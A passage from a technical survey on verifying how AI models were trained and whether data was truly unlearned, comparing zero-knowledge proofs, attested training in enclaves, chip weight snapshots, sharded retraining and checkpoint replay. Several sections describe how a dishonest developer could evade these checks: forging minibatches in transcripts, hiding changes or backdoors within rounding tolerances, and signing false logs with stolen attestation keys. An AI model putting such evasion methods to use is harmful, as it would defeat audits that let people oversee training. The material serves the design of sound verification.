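Sumcheck requires exact arithmetic in which the grouping of additions doesn't change the result. Floating-point arithmetic on GPUs meets neither condition because it rounds after nearly every operation. Most systems therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers, like the hundredths in the example, and prove that version of the computation.

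Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof covers a different computation from the one the GPU performed. The mismatch may be acceptable when a model answers one question, but in training the rounding differences build up from step to step. A developer could avoid the mismatch by training entirely in fixed-point arithmetic and deploying the resulting weights, which is practical for very small models. Otherwise, the developer has to prove that each GPU step roughly matches a fixed-point step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* states its guarantee against swapped examples, skipped updates and changed settings only "under quantization/approximation tolerances", so the verifier must again work out what a developer could hide within a tolerance.

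A prover can also write floating-point rules as constraints. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, treats these as integers, and shows that the multiplication, addition and rounding followed the standard. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, compared with roughly one in fixed-point arithmetic. Theorists are looking for proofs that tolerate rounding directly, for instance in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a method of this kind could reduce the computation in the most demanding part of their proofs by a factor of 10 to 100.

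### Three proofs for one deletion

Eisenhofer and colleagues designed their protocol for a developer who trains on records from many users and receives requests to add or delete some. Everyone agrees beforehand on the rules for initializing, training and unlearning. The developer keeps two lists of hashes, one for the training records and one for the deleted records. After every update, it publishes a hash of each list, a hash of the model and a hash of any other saved training state. An opening proof shows that both lists started empty and that the initial weights followed the agreed rule. Three kinds of proof follow:

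- **Proof of training.** When users add records, the developer proves that it applied the agreed training rule to the previous state and the new records. The proof also shows that the list of deleted records has not changed and that none of the new records is on it.
- **Proof of unlearning.** After a deletion request, the developer proves that it applied the agreed unlearning rule, removed the records from the training list and added them to the deleted list without dropping any earlier entry.
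- **Proof of non-membership.** The developer shows the owner that the record is on the deleted list. Since the other proofs establish that the two lists have no record in common, it cannot be on the training list.

With an ordinary Merkle tree, proving that a document was missing meant handing over the whole list of leaves. Here the owner needs only a path through a hash chain. Suppose the developer deletes documents B, C and D in that order, with hashes b, c and d, and the chain starts from a fixed value u₀:

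u₁ = H(u₀, b)

u₂ = H(u₁, c)

u₃ = H(u₂, d)

The developer publishes u₃. To prove that C is on the list, it gives u₁ and d to C's owner. The owner hashes C, computes u₂ and then u₃, and compares the result with the published value. To add another document, the developer computes one more hash from u₃, so it can easily prove that the earlier entries are intact. But the path gets longer with every document that follows C.

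Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that a developer cannot obtain a valid proof of deleting a record and later return the record to the training list, unless it breaks the hash function or the proof system. This protection lasts only as long as someone checks the proofs for all later updates. Data owners could have an auditor they trust do the checking.

They tested the protocol by training a linear model in three passes over 100 records with ten features each, then deleting ten of the records. The table compares retraining with two approximate methods. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the stored updates, and the other runs training in reverse on the deleted records to raise the model's loss on them.

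| | Retraining | Amnesiac unlearning | Raising the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 8.1 million | 0.6 million | 0.9 million |
| Time to prove unlearning | 4 min 58 s | 2 min 18 s | 53 s |
| Time to check the proof | 1 min 48 s | 49 s | 20 s |

Amnesiac unlearning needs the fewest constraints but takes longer to prove than unlearning by raising the loss, partly because the developer must also prove that the stored updates are genuine. The number of constraints and the proving time rise steeply with the size of the model. For a neural network with four hidden neurons and about 50 weights, the proof of training alone had 42 million constraints and took 24 minutes.

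The non-membership proof shows less for the two approximate methods than for retraining. A retrained model has learned only from the records on the training list, but an approximately unlearned model also learned from the deleted records before unlearning, even though the list omits them.

The scheme also treats identical documents from two users as different records, because each record includes its owner's identifier. A developer could therefore delete the publisher's document and add it again through a fake account. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open because an honest user might hold a copy of the same document.

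### Masks in place of lists

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, leave the committed dataset unchanged and add a secret, committed mask that switches parts of it off. In the simplest case, each training example i has a bit bᵢ, which is 1 if the example counts and 0 if its owner has asked for its removal. The developer retrains from the beginning with the masked gradient

g = Σᵢ bᵢgᵢ / Σᵢ bᵢ

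where gᵢ is the gradient of example i. The earlier pair of documents had gradients of 0.4 and 0.2, with an average of 0.3. Setting the second document's bit to 0 gives 0.4 / 1 = 0.4, as if that document had never been in the minibatch.

A larger mask, with one bit for every feature of every example, can remove part of an example, such as the pixels that show a face. For class labels, a mask bit of 1 flips the label instead of erasing it, so the developer can correct a wrong label. When a new request arrives, the developer combines the old and new masks so that a removed item stays removed. If the old mask is 110 and the new one is 011, the result is 010. A label correction, however, can be undone by a second flip.

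Only the mask changes from one request to the next, so the equations stay the same. The mask also hides which items the developer removed and how many, while the fixed dataset prevents the developer from adding new ones. However, the equations still take the masked items as inputs, so the scheme as described seems to require the developer to keep the deleted documents for later proofs. This is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to erase them.

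Wang and colleagues measured proofs of single training steps with minibatches of 50 examples on an ordinary desktop processor. Proving a step took 0.37 seconds for a linear model with four features and 0.94 seconds for a neural network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. The masks added less than 2 percent to the number of constraints. Each proof was 192 bytes and took 0.2 seconds to check. With this proof system, proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so proving 78,000 steps of the neural network, which has about 40 weights, would take around 20 hours.

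The small proofs come from Groth16, a proof system that needs a trusted setup. Whoever runs the setup generates public settings from secret random numbers and must then destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. A publisher should not accept a setup that the developer ran alone. Spartan, the proof system Eisenhofer and colleagues used, needs no trusted setup.

### Defences against data forging

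A proof that the developer ran the declared steps does not rule out data forging, in which the developer picks permitted minibatches whose updates resemble those of forbidden ones. Wang and colleagues add two defences.

One takes the choice of minibatches away from the developer. It picks the examples in each minibatch with a verifiable random function, which uses a secret key to produce a random-looking number, along with a proof that the number is correct. With 256 examples, one of them deleted, and minibatches of ten, a developer who could choose freely could search about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ minibatches for a good imitation. With the random function, it gets 26 per pass through the data. Wang and colleagues do not calculate the remaining chance of a successful forgery. The developer must also be unable to choose the key or the function's inputs, or it could try many and keep the most convenient.

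The other defence checks for near-duplicates of deleted examples. Before each update, the developer proves whether any example in the minibatch has a gradient close to that of a deleted one. This took 0.62 seconds per step for the linear model. The check might flag a review that quotes the publisher's document at length, but it does not determine whether the review should be removed. Removing it could infringe its author's rights, and a malicious owner could use deletion requests to get other people's data removed from the model.

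Eisenhofer and colleagues trained on one record at a time, so Wang and colleagues overstate the difference when they say that the earlier protocol works only when each update uses the whole dataset. The earlier protocol does lack a specific defence against forging. *zkUnlearner* covers only retraining, whereas *ZK-APEX* (2025) proposes proofs for approximate unlearning.

### Proving small parts of a frontier run

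None of these systems comes close to the size of a frontier model. In their June 2026 design, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make the problem smaller by proving only randomly chosen parts of a run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of one training step.
2. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step. A device under the auditor's control separately hashes the traffic between machines.
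3. Once the hashes for a stretch of training are final, the auditor picks a step, one of its intermediate results and some random entries in it.
4. The developer reruns the step on its GPUs and passes the values to a proof program. The program checks them against the published hashes and recalculates only the chosen entries, using the GPU's floating-point rules.

Without the network device, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place. The device cannot observe traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

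The auditor checks 4,605 entries of each result. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about one in 10²⁰. But a layer's output for 2,048 tokens has about 34 million entries, and if only one is wrong, the chance of checking it is about 0.014 percent. The design relies on its other checks to catch such small changes. The smallest change that a cheater could exploit is an open question.

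For a run of 100,000 steps on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest this mix of checks:

| Part proved | Number of checks | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| A whole step | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

The total, $326,000, is about 0.3 percent of an assumed $100 million training budget. Determinism and hashing add another 2 to 10 percent. These checks would cover at most about a tenth of the steps, and only a single operation in most of those.

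The design is better suited to rules about total computation than to the publisher's complaint. If a developer secretly trains on twice the declared data, seven random checks of the inputs catch it 99 percent of the time. The publisher's five million tokens would be a tiny fraction of Llama's 15.6 trillion, so the auditor would need about 14 million checks to have the same chance of catching them.

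### Two very different estimates of the overhead

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at roughly 500,000-fold. At that rate, Llama's 26 million GPU-hours would become 13 trillion, or $26 trillion at $2 per GPU-hour. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the overhead of their own method as about five orders of magnitude lower.

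Most of that saving comes from leaving nearly all of the run unproved. By their figures, proving a whole step takes about 7,200 GPU-hours, even though the proof program recalculates only a sample of the entries. They assume a batch of 2,048 tokens, which the GPUs could process in about 12 GPU-seconds, so the proof takes some two million times as much computation as the step. Most of Llama's actual steps used 8 or 16 million tokens. For a step of 16 million tokens, their formulas give more than 200 times as many constraints, so the proof would still take tens of thousands of times as much computation as the step. The two estimates therefore cover different guarantees, since one is for a proof of everything and the other is for a random audit that keeps the developer's secrets.

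Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. They list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has proved the gradient computation of a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a model with only a million weights, and failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They have measured the slowdown from determinism on a smaller model but have only estimated the hashing and proving overhead for a frontier run, so "possible" in the paper's title refers to a plausible plan that has not yet been built.

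Short unlearning runs look more promising. Replaying the 170-GPU-hour run from the earlier cost comparison would cost about $340. If VeriLoRA's thousandfold overhead held for a model of that size, a full proof would cost about $340,000. With a 500,000-fold overhead, it would cost $170 million.

### What a perfect proof would leave to trust

Even if proofs took no compute and covered every step, the verifier would still have to trust that the equations describe the right procedure. If the programming error in OPEN-1B, which set some gradients to zero, had also been written into the equations, the proof would have passed. Secrecy makes such errors harder to find. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor sees only a hash of the description of the training step, but would have to read an unlearning procedure to judge whether it was any good.

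A zero-knowledge proof can show that the model was trained on the committed data and that a particular record was not in it, but it also prevents the publisher from searching that data for paraphrases, summaries or long quotations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest having the developer prove how much of a random sample of the data a public classifier flags. The classifier could be a program that detects copied text, although it could miss reworded passages.

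The publisher could check the finished model for signs of memorization without seeing the data. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses passages, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. An unusually low loss on the publisher's documents would suggest that the model had memorized them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a passage of 512 tokens. Such a proof does not show how the developer trained the model.

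Finally, the proof has to cover the model that people use. Customers who download the weights can compare hashes, provided the scheme hashes the weights in the form the developer releases. Customers of a hosted model would need a proof with each answer. Xia and colleagues list one system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-weight model processed 2,048 tokens correctly. They also list a much faster one from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model on a single H100.

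## Confidential computing and attested training logs

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that can sign statements about the program it runs. If a developer trains a model inside one, the processor can sign a statement that a particular program, given data with a particular hash, produced weights with a particular hash. As with a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier checks the statement without rerunning the training or seeing the data. Training is only slightly slower than usual, but the verifier has to trust the company that made the processor.

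### How a processor attests to a training run

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let an application create an enclave, a region of memory that other programs and even the operating system cannot read or change. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use enclaves to sign statements about how a developer made a model. For a training run, the process works like this:

1. The processor loads the training program into an enclave and hashes the enclave's initial memory. This hash, called the measurement, also covers PyTorch and the other software files that the program uses.
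2. The program hashes each data file as it reads it, so the developer cannot swap the file between hashing and training.
3. The program trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. The processor signs the measurement together with the program's hashes. The signed result is called a quote.
5. The verifier checks that the manufacturer certified the signing key, that the measurement belongs to a program it has examined, and that the other hashes match the committed data and the delivered model.

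Checking such a quote from a distance is called remote attestation. The verifier still has to read the program's source code, because a program that hashed one folder and trained on another would produce a valid quote for a false statement. The verifier also has to confirm, with a reproducible build, that the source code gives the same measurement as the one in the quote.

Laminator can also sign statements about the makeup of a dataset, a model's accuracy on a test, and which model gave a particular answer. The verifier connects these statements through the hashes they share. Adding another kind of statement mostly requires writing another measuring program. One such program could search the training data for the publisher's documents, including near-copies, and sign the result along with the data's hash. The publisher would learn the result without seeing the data. Duddu and colleagues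 tested Laminator on small models, with between about 12,000 and 15 million weights.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes newer hardware that also protects GPUs in this way. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode extends the protection to the GPUs and encrypts the traffic between them and the processor, and among the GPUs. The verifier receives one signed report from the processor and another from the GPU. The measurement now covers much more software than a single program, so the verifier has more code to examine.

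Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a machine with eight B200 GPUs:

| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Answering queries on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Answering queries on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Answering queries on one GPU, patched software | under 1% |
| Answering queries on one GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% |

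With confidential computing, the GPUs calculate almost as fast as usual. Training slows down because they constantly exchange gradients and other results, and encryption reduces the bandwidth between them by 10 to 18 percent.

Earlier estimates were far higher. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average. With n GPUs, each exchange of gradients requires 4(n − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption per GPU. The largest version of GPT-2 makes 142 exchanges per step, so four GPUs need 1,704 rounds each, and training took 41.6 times as long. Sending fewer, larger batches of gradients reduced this to about three times. Nvidia had not released the necessary drivers, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own GPU software, which makes the B200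 measurements a better guide to current hardware.

Those measurements cover only one machine. If the same slowdown applied to the training of Llama 3.1 405B, it would add 2.6 to 3.4 million GPU-hours, at least ten times the computation needed to replay 1 percent of the run. The real increase could be larger, because Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the processors to become the main bottleneck when traffic passes between machines.

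### Signing a deletion

*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses an SGX enclave to attest to exact unlearning. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each one. Within a shard, it adds the data slice by slice and saves a submodel after each slice. To delete a record, it returns to the submodel saved before that record's slice was added and retrains from there. If a shard has six slices and the record is in the fifth, the developer retrains only the last two submodels.

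The enclave signs three kinds of statement:

- The training set now consists of these records.
- The agreed program trained this submodel on those records.
- This submodel gave this answer to a query.

The third statement stops the developer from removing a document from one copy of the model while serving customers from another. Checking every answer by hand would be tedious, so Weng and colleagues add a second enclave that checks the answers automatically and reports failures.

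The version of SGX in wide use at the time left only about 94 megabytes of protected memory for applications. The data and submodels therefore stay outside the enclave, in storage that the developer controls. A dishonest developer could give the enclave an old submodel trained on a deleted record. To prevent this, the enclave generates a secret random number for each submodel and includes it in that submodel's hash. When the developer deletes a record, the enclave discards the numbers for the affected submodels, so the old copies no longer pass the hash check.

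The enclave also saves memory by storing a 12-bit fingerprint of each record instead of a full hash. The fingerprints for 56,073 records take 192 kilobytes. Two records can share a fingerprint, so about 0.3 percent of the time a deleted record would still seem present. A separate marker for each record helps resolve these cases.

Weng and colleagues tested the system on one shard with a two-layer network, which is far simpler than a language model. They assume that the programs have no bugs, and they do not address copied data or models, or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that their zero-knowledge protocol relies only on cryptography, whereas Weng and colleagues' system also relies on the enclave being sound.

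### Training outside the enclave and checking inside

A large language model would not fit in an ordinary processor's enclave, so in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the developer train on unprotected GPUs and use an enclave only to check parts of the run afterwards. Their system, AFTUNE, divides a fine-tuning run into blocks by both layers and steps. For example, a 128-step run of a 32-layer model has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks if each block covers four layers and eight steps.

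During training, the developer saves and hashes the values that pass between blocks, each of which covers a group of layers over a group of steps. Activations and gradients pass between groups of layers, while the weights and optimizer state pass between groups of steps. After the run, the client chooses a block, and the enclave loads it, checks the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the results. The enclave never has to hold the whole model, and the client never sees the weights. Each block's inputs are other blocks' outputs, so the client can trace them back to the base model's published hash and its own data.

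Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on two language models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two image models. The table gives the settings that slowed training least, for 2,048 training examples:

| Model | Normal training | With AFTUNE | Slowdown | Storage | Checking one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 115 s | 128 s | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63 s | 74 s | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
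| DINOv2-Giant | 24 s | 30 s | 25% | 10 GB | 74 s |
| ViT-Large | 6.8 s | 8.6 s | 26% | 2.3 GB | 22 s |

By comparison, training ViT-Large entirely inside the enclave took 211 seconds, about 31 times as long as normal. The table's figures are for a simple optimizer. Switching Llama-3.1-8B to AdamW, with slightly smaller blocks, raised its slowdown from 21 to 33 percent.

Checking everything is slow. With blocks of four layers by eight steps, each check of Llama-3.1-8B took 48 seconds, so all 128 blocks would take about 1.7 hours of enclave time for a run that took about a minute. Several enclaves can share the work, or the client can check a random sample. Jin and colleagues calculated the odds for this model and block size:

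| Deviation | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half the steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replacing every layer at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Altering 20% of the weights at one step | 30% | 51.4% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples, any block checked | 20% | 35.9% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples, only input blocks checked | 10% | 97.8% |

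The last result is less impressive than it looks. The 10 percent appears to refer to all the blocks in the run, and only about one block in eight handles input data, so the client would be checking most of the input blocks. A developer who expected this check could also record honest inputs and add the effect of forbidden documents to the weights of later layers. The input blocks would then pass, and the client would find the change only by checking the later blocks.

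AFTUNE also needs a tolerance, because the enclave's processor rounds differently from the GPUs. Jin and colleagues tried to hide attacks within it. The weight changes needed to plant a backdoor during training were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences in honest runs. But when they checked a model's answers in bfloat16, the tolerance allowed changes that altered those answers, so they recommend at least 32-bit numbers for such checks.

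The check on training compares the error with the size of the weights, whereas Fang and colleagues recommended comparing it with the size of the update. A fine-tuning update can be tiny relative to the weights, so a forger might skip an update and still pass the check. Jin and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Chips that log what they are training

All these designs check a run that the developer chooses to submit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to find runs that the developer has not declared:

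1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software pauses the work and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory.
2. It stores the hash where only that software can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. Inspectors later examine a random sample of the developer's chips and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a training transcript that leads to matching weights.

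The random timing matters because a developer who knew the schedule could load innocuous weights just before each snapshot. The sample can be fairly small when the runs are large. Suppose a rule covers runs above 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of the computation that trained Llama 3.1 405B, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. For a developer with 100,000 H100s, about 770 chip inspections a year would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of catching a run of twice the limit within a month of its end.

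For the publisher, this would help most with full retraining. The developer could no longer keep the old model and submit a fabricated retraining log, because the chips would hold no snapshots matching it. The paper suggests that snapshots could also cover models answering queries, which might reveal that the developer was still running the old model on monitored chips.

Short unlearning runs would usually go undetected. The 170-GPU-hour run from the earlier cost comparison would leave an average of 0.7 snapshots in total across all its chips, and inspectors would have to pick the right chip to find one.

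### Physical access and other objections

Confidential computing mainly protects customers who rent computers from a cloud company they do not fully trust. In an unlearning dispute, the developer under suspicion may own the machines and have unlimited physical access to them. In 2025, several academic teams published physical attacks on the protected memory of Intel and AMD server processors, and some extracted the keys that sign attestations. A developer with such a key could sign a log for a run that never happened, and the signature would look genuine. GPU attestation is also vulnerable, because the verifier relies on the processor's report as well as the GPU's.

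Intel and AMD responded that these products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access to the hardware. That is reasonable for a customer whose cloud provider guards the building, but it does little to reassure a verifier when the developer controls the building. Nvidia's stated threat model is somewhat broader. According to Lee and colleagues, it includes attackers who tap the links between chips, but it assumes that everything inside the chip packages is safe and excludes side-channel attacks. Su and colleagues call hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

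The Chinchilla paper anticipated this problem in 2023, acknowledging that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation. It proposes inspecting chips at random, since most physical attacks leave damage, and adding tamper-evident packaging. But an attack on the signals outside a chip might leave the chip unmarked, so the packaging would also have to cover the memory and connections. Another option is to train in a data center run by a third party that keeps the developer away from the machines, but the verifier would then have to trust that third party.

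Attestation also concentrates trust in a few manufacturers. Intel or Nvidia could certify a key for a fake device by mistake, through corruption or under government pressure. Published designs for the security circuits would let outsiders look for backdoors. The Chinchilla paper reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use one such design, Caliptra. A published design does not show that a particular chip was built to match it, and the paper leaves supply-chain tampering unsolved. The network device that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would give auditors some evidence that does not come from the developer's chips.

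New hardware would also take years to spread. The Chinchilla paper notes that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had been sold by 2023, many without the security features its plan requires, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. It predicts that these chips will matter less as newer ones outperform them. Developers can start producing signed training logs sooner, because recent Nvidia GPUs already support attestation, but they cannot obtain a signed log for a model they have already trained without attestation.

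### Replay and attestation compared

| | Replaying a sample | Attested training |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | Its own hardware and software, and a fair draw | The manufacturer, the secrecy of its keys, and the measured program |
| Steps covered | Those in the sample | All |
| Extra work for the developer | Checkpoints, and determinism if replay is exact | 10–13% slower training on one machine |
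| Work for the verifier | Replay on suitable hardware | Checking signatures and source code |
| Access to data and weights | Needed for the sampled steps | Not needed |
| If doubts arise later | Replay more steps | No further test without a transcript |

Replay also requires trust. Su and colleagues assume that a majority of auditors are honest, that someone calibrated the tolerance honestly, and that the developer keeps its evidence available. A verifier with the full transcript can remove some of these assumptions by replaying steps itself, but it has no comparable way to test whether someone has stolen a signing key from a processor or from Liu and Sharma's obfuscated monitor.

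Signed logs and checkpoint replay also fail in different ways, so a verifier gains by asking for both. A developer with a stolen key could sign a false log covering every step, but if it also had to commit to checkpoints, the log would have to match a replay of randomly sampled steps. An accurate signed log would cover the steps outside that sample, where a developer might otherwise hide training on the publisher's documents.

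## Auditing exact unlearning by replaying the retraining

A developer who retrains a model without the publisher's documents can submit the transcript of that run, and a verifier can check it by any of the methods described so far. Such retraining is exact unlearning. Under the strict definition in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), training on a record and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of models as never training on the record. The definition uses distributions because two honest runs on the same data can end with different weights.

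Full retraining meets this definition, but for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B it would take another 26 million GPU-hours. A developer can reduce the compute needed by dividing the training so that each document affects only one part of the model, or by restarting from a checkpoint saved before the documents first appeared.

### Splitting the data into shards

Weng and colleagues' enclave system is built on Bourtoule and colleagues' SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. SISA trains a separate model on each shard of the data, slice by slice, and the models never exchange gradients. Every query goes to all the models, and the system takes a majority vote or averages their scores.

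Suppose a developer divides a million documents into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a model on each. To remove one document, it retrains the model for that document's shard on the other 49,999, which is 5 percent of the original work. Slicing the shard reduces this further. If there are 50 slices and the document is in slice 41, the developer reloads the model saved after slice 40 and repeats the last ten stages. Later stages take longest because each trains on all the slices so far, so with R slices the expected share of the shard's training to repeat is still 2/3 + 1/(3R), or 67 percent for 50 slices. Removing one random document would therefore take about 3.4 percent of the original training.

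The savings shrink quickly when requests arrive together. If K random documents have to go from N documents in S shards, the expected number of documents to retrain on, ignoring slices, is

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

For a million documents in 20 shards, this gives:

| Documents removed | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 8 | 33.7% |
| 20 | 64.1% |
| 60 | 95.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.5% |

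The publisher's 5,000 documents would almost certainly be spread across every shard, so sharding would save no retraining. The developer could have avoided this by putting each publisher's documents in a single shard. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a related idea, grouping records by how likely their owners were to request removal. This reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7 to 94.4 percent because the shards were unequal in size.

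With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled eight removals from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 removals from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, SISA handled 39 removals only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. The share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points, because each model had seen too few examples of each class.

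Starting every shard from a model already trained on public data recovers most of the accuracy. In a test with ten shards, the loss was about four points. But all the shards then share whatever the starting model learned, so retraining one shard cannot remove a document that was in the public data. For a language model, SISA would also mean running 20 models to answer each query. Later systems such as S3T confine each group of documents to small added components instead of whole models, and they also leave the shared base model unchanged.

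*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee covers only requests that aren't reactions to the model's behaviour. It doesn't cover a publisher's request to remove documents because the model has quoted them. Drawing each shard independently, so that a document can land in several shards or none, makes it possible to extend the guarantee to such requests.

### Going back to a clean checkpoint

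A developer with a single model can return to the last checkpoint before the documents first appeared and repeat the rest of the run without them. If they first appeared at step 800,000 of 1,000,000, the developer repeats a fifth of the run, which would take about 5 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B.

Developers usually shuffle their data, though, so a large set of documents will seldom first appear so late. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) calculates how much of the run the developer should expect to repeat. If m documents sit at random positions in a single-pass run, the earliest is on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so the developer has to repeat an average of m/(m + 1) of the run. That is half the run for one document, 95 percent for 20, and 99.98 percent for the publisher's 5,000. If the run makes ten passes, every document appears in the first, so the developer has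 to repeat at least nine-tenths of the run. Rollback therefore saves much retraining only if the developer trained on the disputed source late, for example because it expected removal requests.

The developer also needs a rule for handling the gaps that removed documents leave in the repeated run. In the earlier one-weight example, two documents with gradients of 0.4 and 0.2 moved the weight from 0.50 to 0.47. If the second document is removed, the developer could average over the one that remains, which moves the weight to 0.46. The developer could also keep dividing by two, which moves it to 0.48, or fill the gap with the next document and shift all the later minibatches. All three rules use only permitted documents but lead to different models, so a verifier who wants an exact match has to know which rule the developer chose.

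Abdullah X replays the training with the recorded minibatch order, random seeds and learning rates, and replaces each removed document with a dummy text that has zero weight. The program sums the losses instead of averaging them, so the contributions of the other documents stay the same. If all of a step's documents have been removed, the program skips the update, because AdamW can change the model's weights even when the gradient is zero.

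Abdullah X tested this filtered replay by further training three existing language models, each on a single GPU. The replay read from a copy of the data without the removed documents, while a reference run gave those documents zero weight. The replay passed if both runs ended in identical states.

| Model | Removed | Values in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Four sets, from 0.1% to 5% of the data | 162 million | Identical |
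| Pythia 2.8B | 1,013 of 20,256 texts | 2.78 billion | Identical |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs | 1.50 billion | Identical |

The optimizer states matched too. For the smallest model, Abdullah X also tried two other methods, dropping the removed texts from their minibatches or repacking the remaining texts into new minibatches. Both gave weights that differed from the reference run's in all four cases.

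Filtered replay was exact but rarely saved much time. For Pythia 2.8B, the original run took 3,183 seconds and the replay took 3,136, because the first removed text came near the start of the data. When the removed texts were all late in the data, the smallest model needed to repeat only 41 percent of its steps. The reference run and the replay shared most of their code, so a bug in that code would have affected both equally. All three models had been trained before the experiment, so the result covers only documents from the further training.

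### What the verifier has to check

A matching replay of the retraining supports the developer's claim only if several other things are true:

1. **The developer fixed the shards and the data order in advance.** Otherwise it could say afterwards that all 5,000 documents were in one shard, retrain that shard, and keep 19 models that had also learned from them. A hash of the assignment, published before training, prevents this.
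2. **The starting checkpoint is clean.** The original transcript has to show that none of the documents appeared before it, and the verifier needs reason to believe that transcript. Going back to step 800,000 saves the developer four-fifths of the computation, but the verifier still has 800,000 earlier steps to sample unless someone audited them at the time.
3. **The new minibatches follow the agreed rule.** With filtered replay, each one should equal the original minibatch minus the removed documents. The verifier can check this by comparing two lists, without a GPU, and then replay a sample of steps to confirm that the developer trained on the listed data.
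4. **No copies remain.** The near-copies and model-written summaries described earlier would carry the documents' influence into the new run, and with SISA a copy may sit in a different shard.
5. **The delivered model is the retrained one.** For SISA, this means checking the hashes of all 20 models and of the program that combines their answers.

Bourtoule and colleagues assumed an honest developer and did not design SISA for this kind of audit. They suggested that developers could publish their code for authorities to inspect. Inspecting the code can show that the procedure would remove a document if run, but verifying that the developer ran it requires evidence from the run itself.

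### Rewriting the old record

A dishonest developer might leave the model alone and rewrite its transcript instead. This is data forging, and Thudi and colleagues describe a simple way to do it. For each step whose minibatch contained the unwanted record:

1. Draw a pool of other records from the training data.
2. Assemble many candidate minibatches from the pool at random.
3. Compute the update that each candidate would give, and write the closest one into the transcript.

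The checkpoints don't change. Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet, a small digit-reading network, and measured the distance between the recorded weights and those the substitute minibatch would produce. The distance fell sharply as minibatches grew, to between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for large ones. Even with substitutes drawn from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance stayed below 10⁻⁴.

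Large minibatches make forging easier because averages of many examples resemble one another. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all the weights. The chance that the average update of b random examples lies further than ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 10 percent for a minibatch of 1,000 and 0.1 percent for one of 100,000. Two minibatches whose average updates both lie within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so a forger can substitute one for the other. Frontier developers use very large minibatches, but σ² tends to grow with the number of weights, so the theorem does not show that forging a frontier run would be easy.

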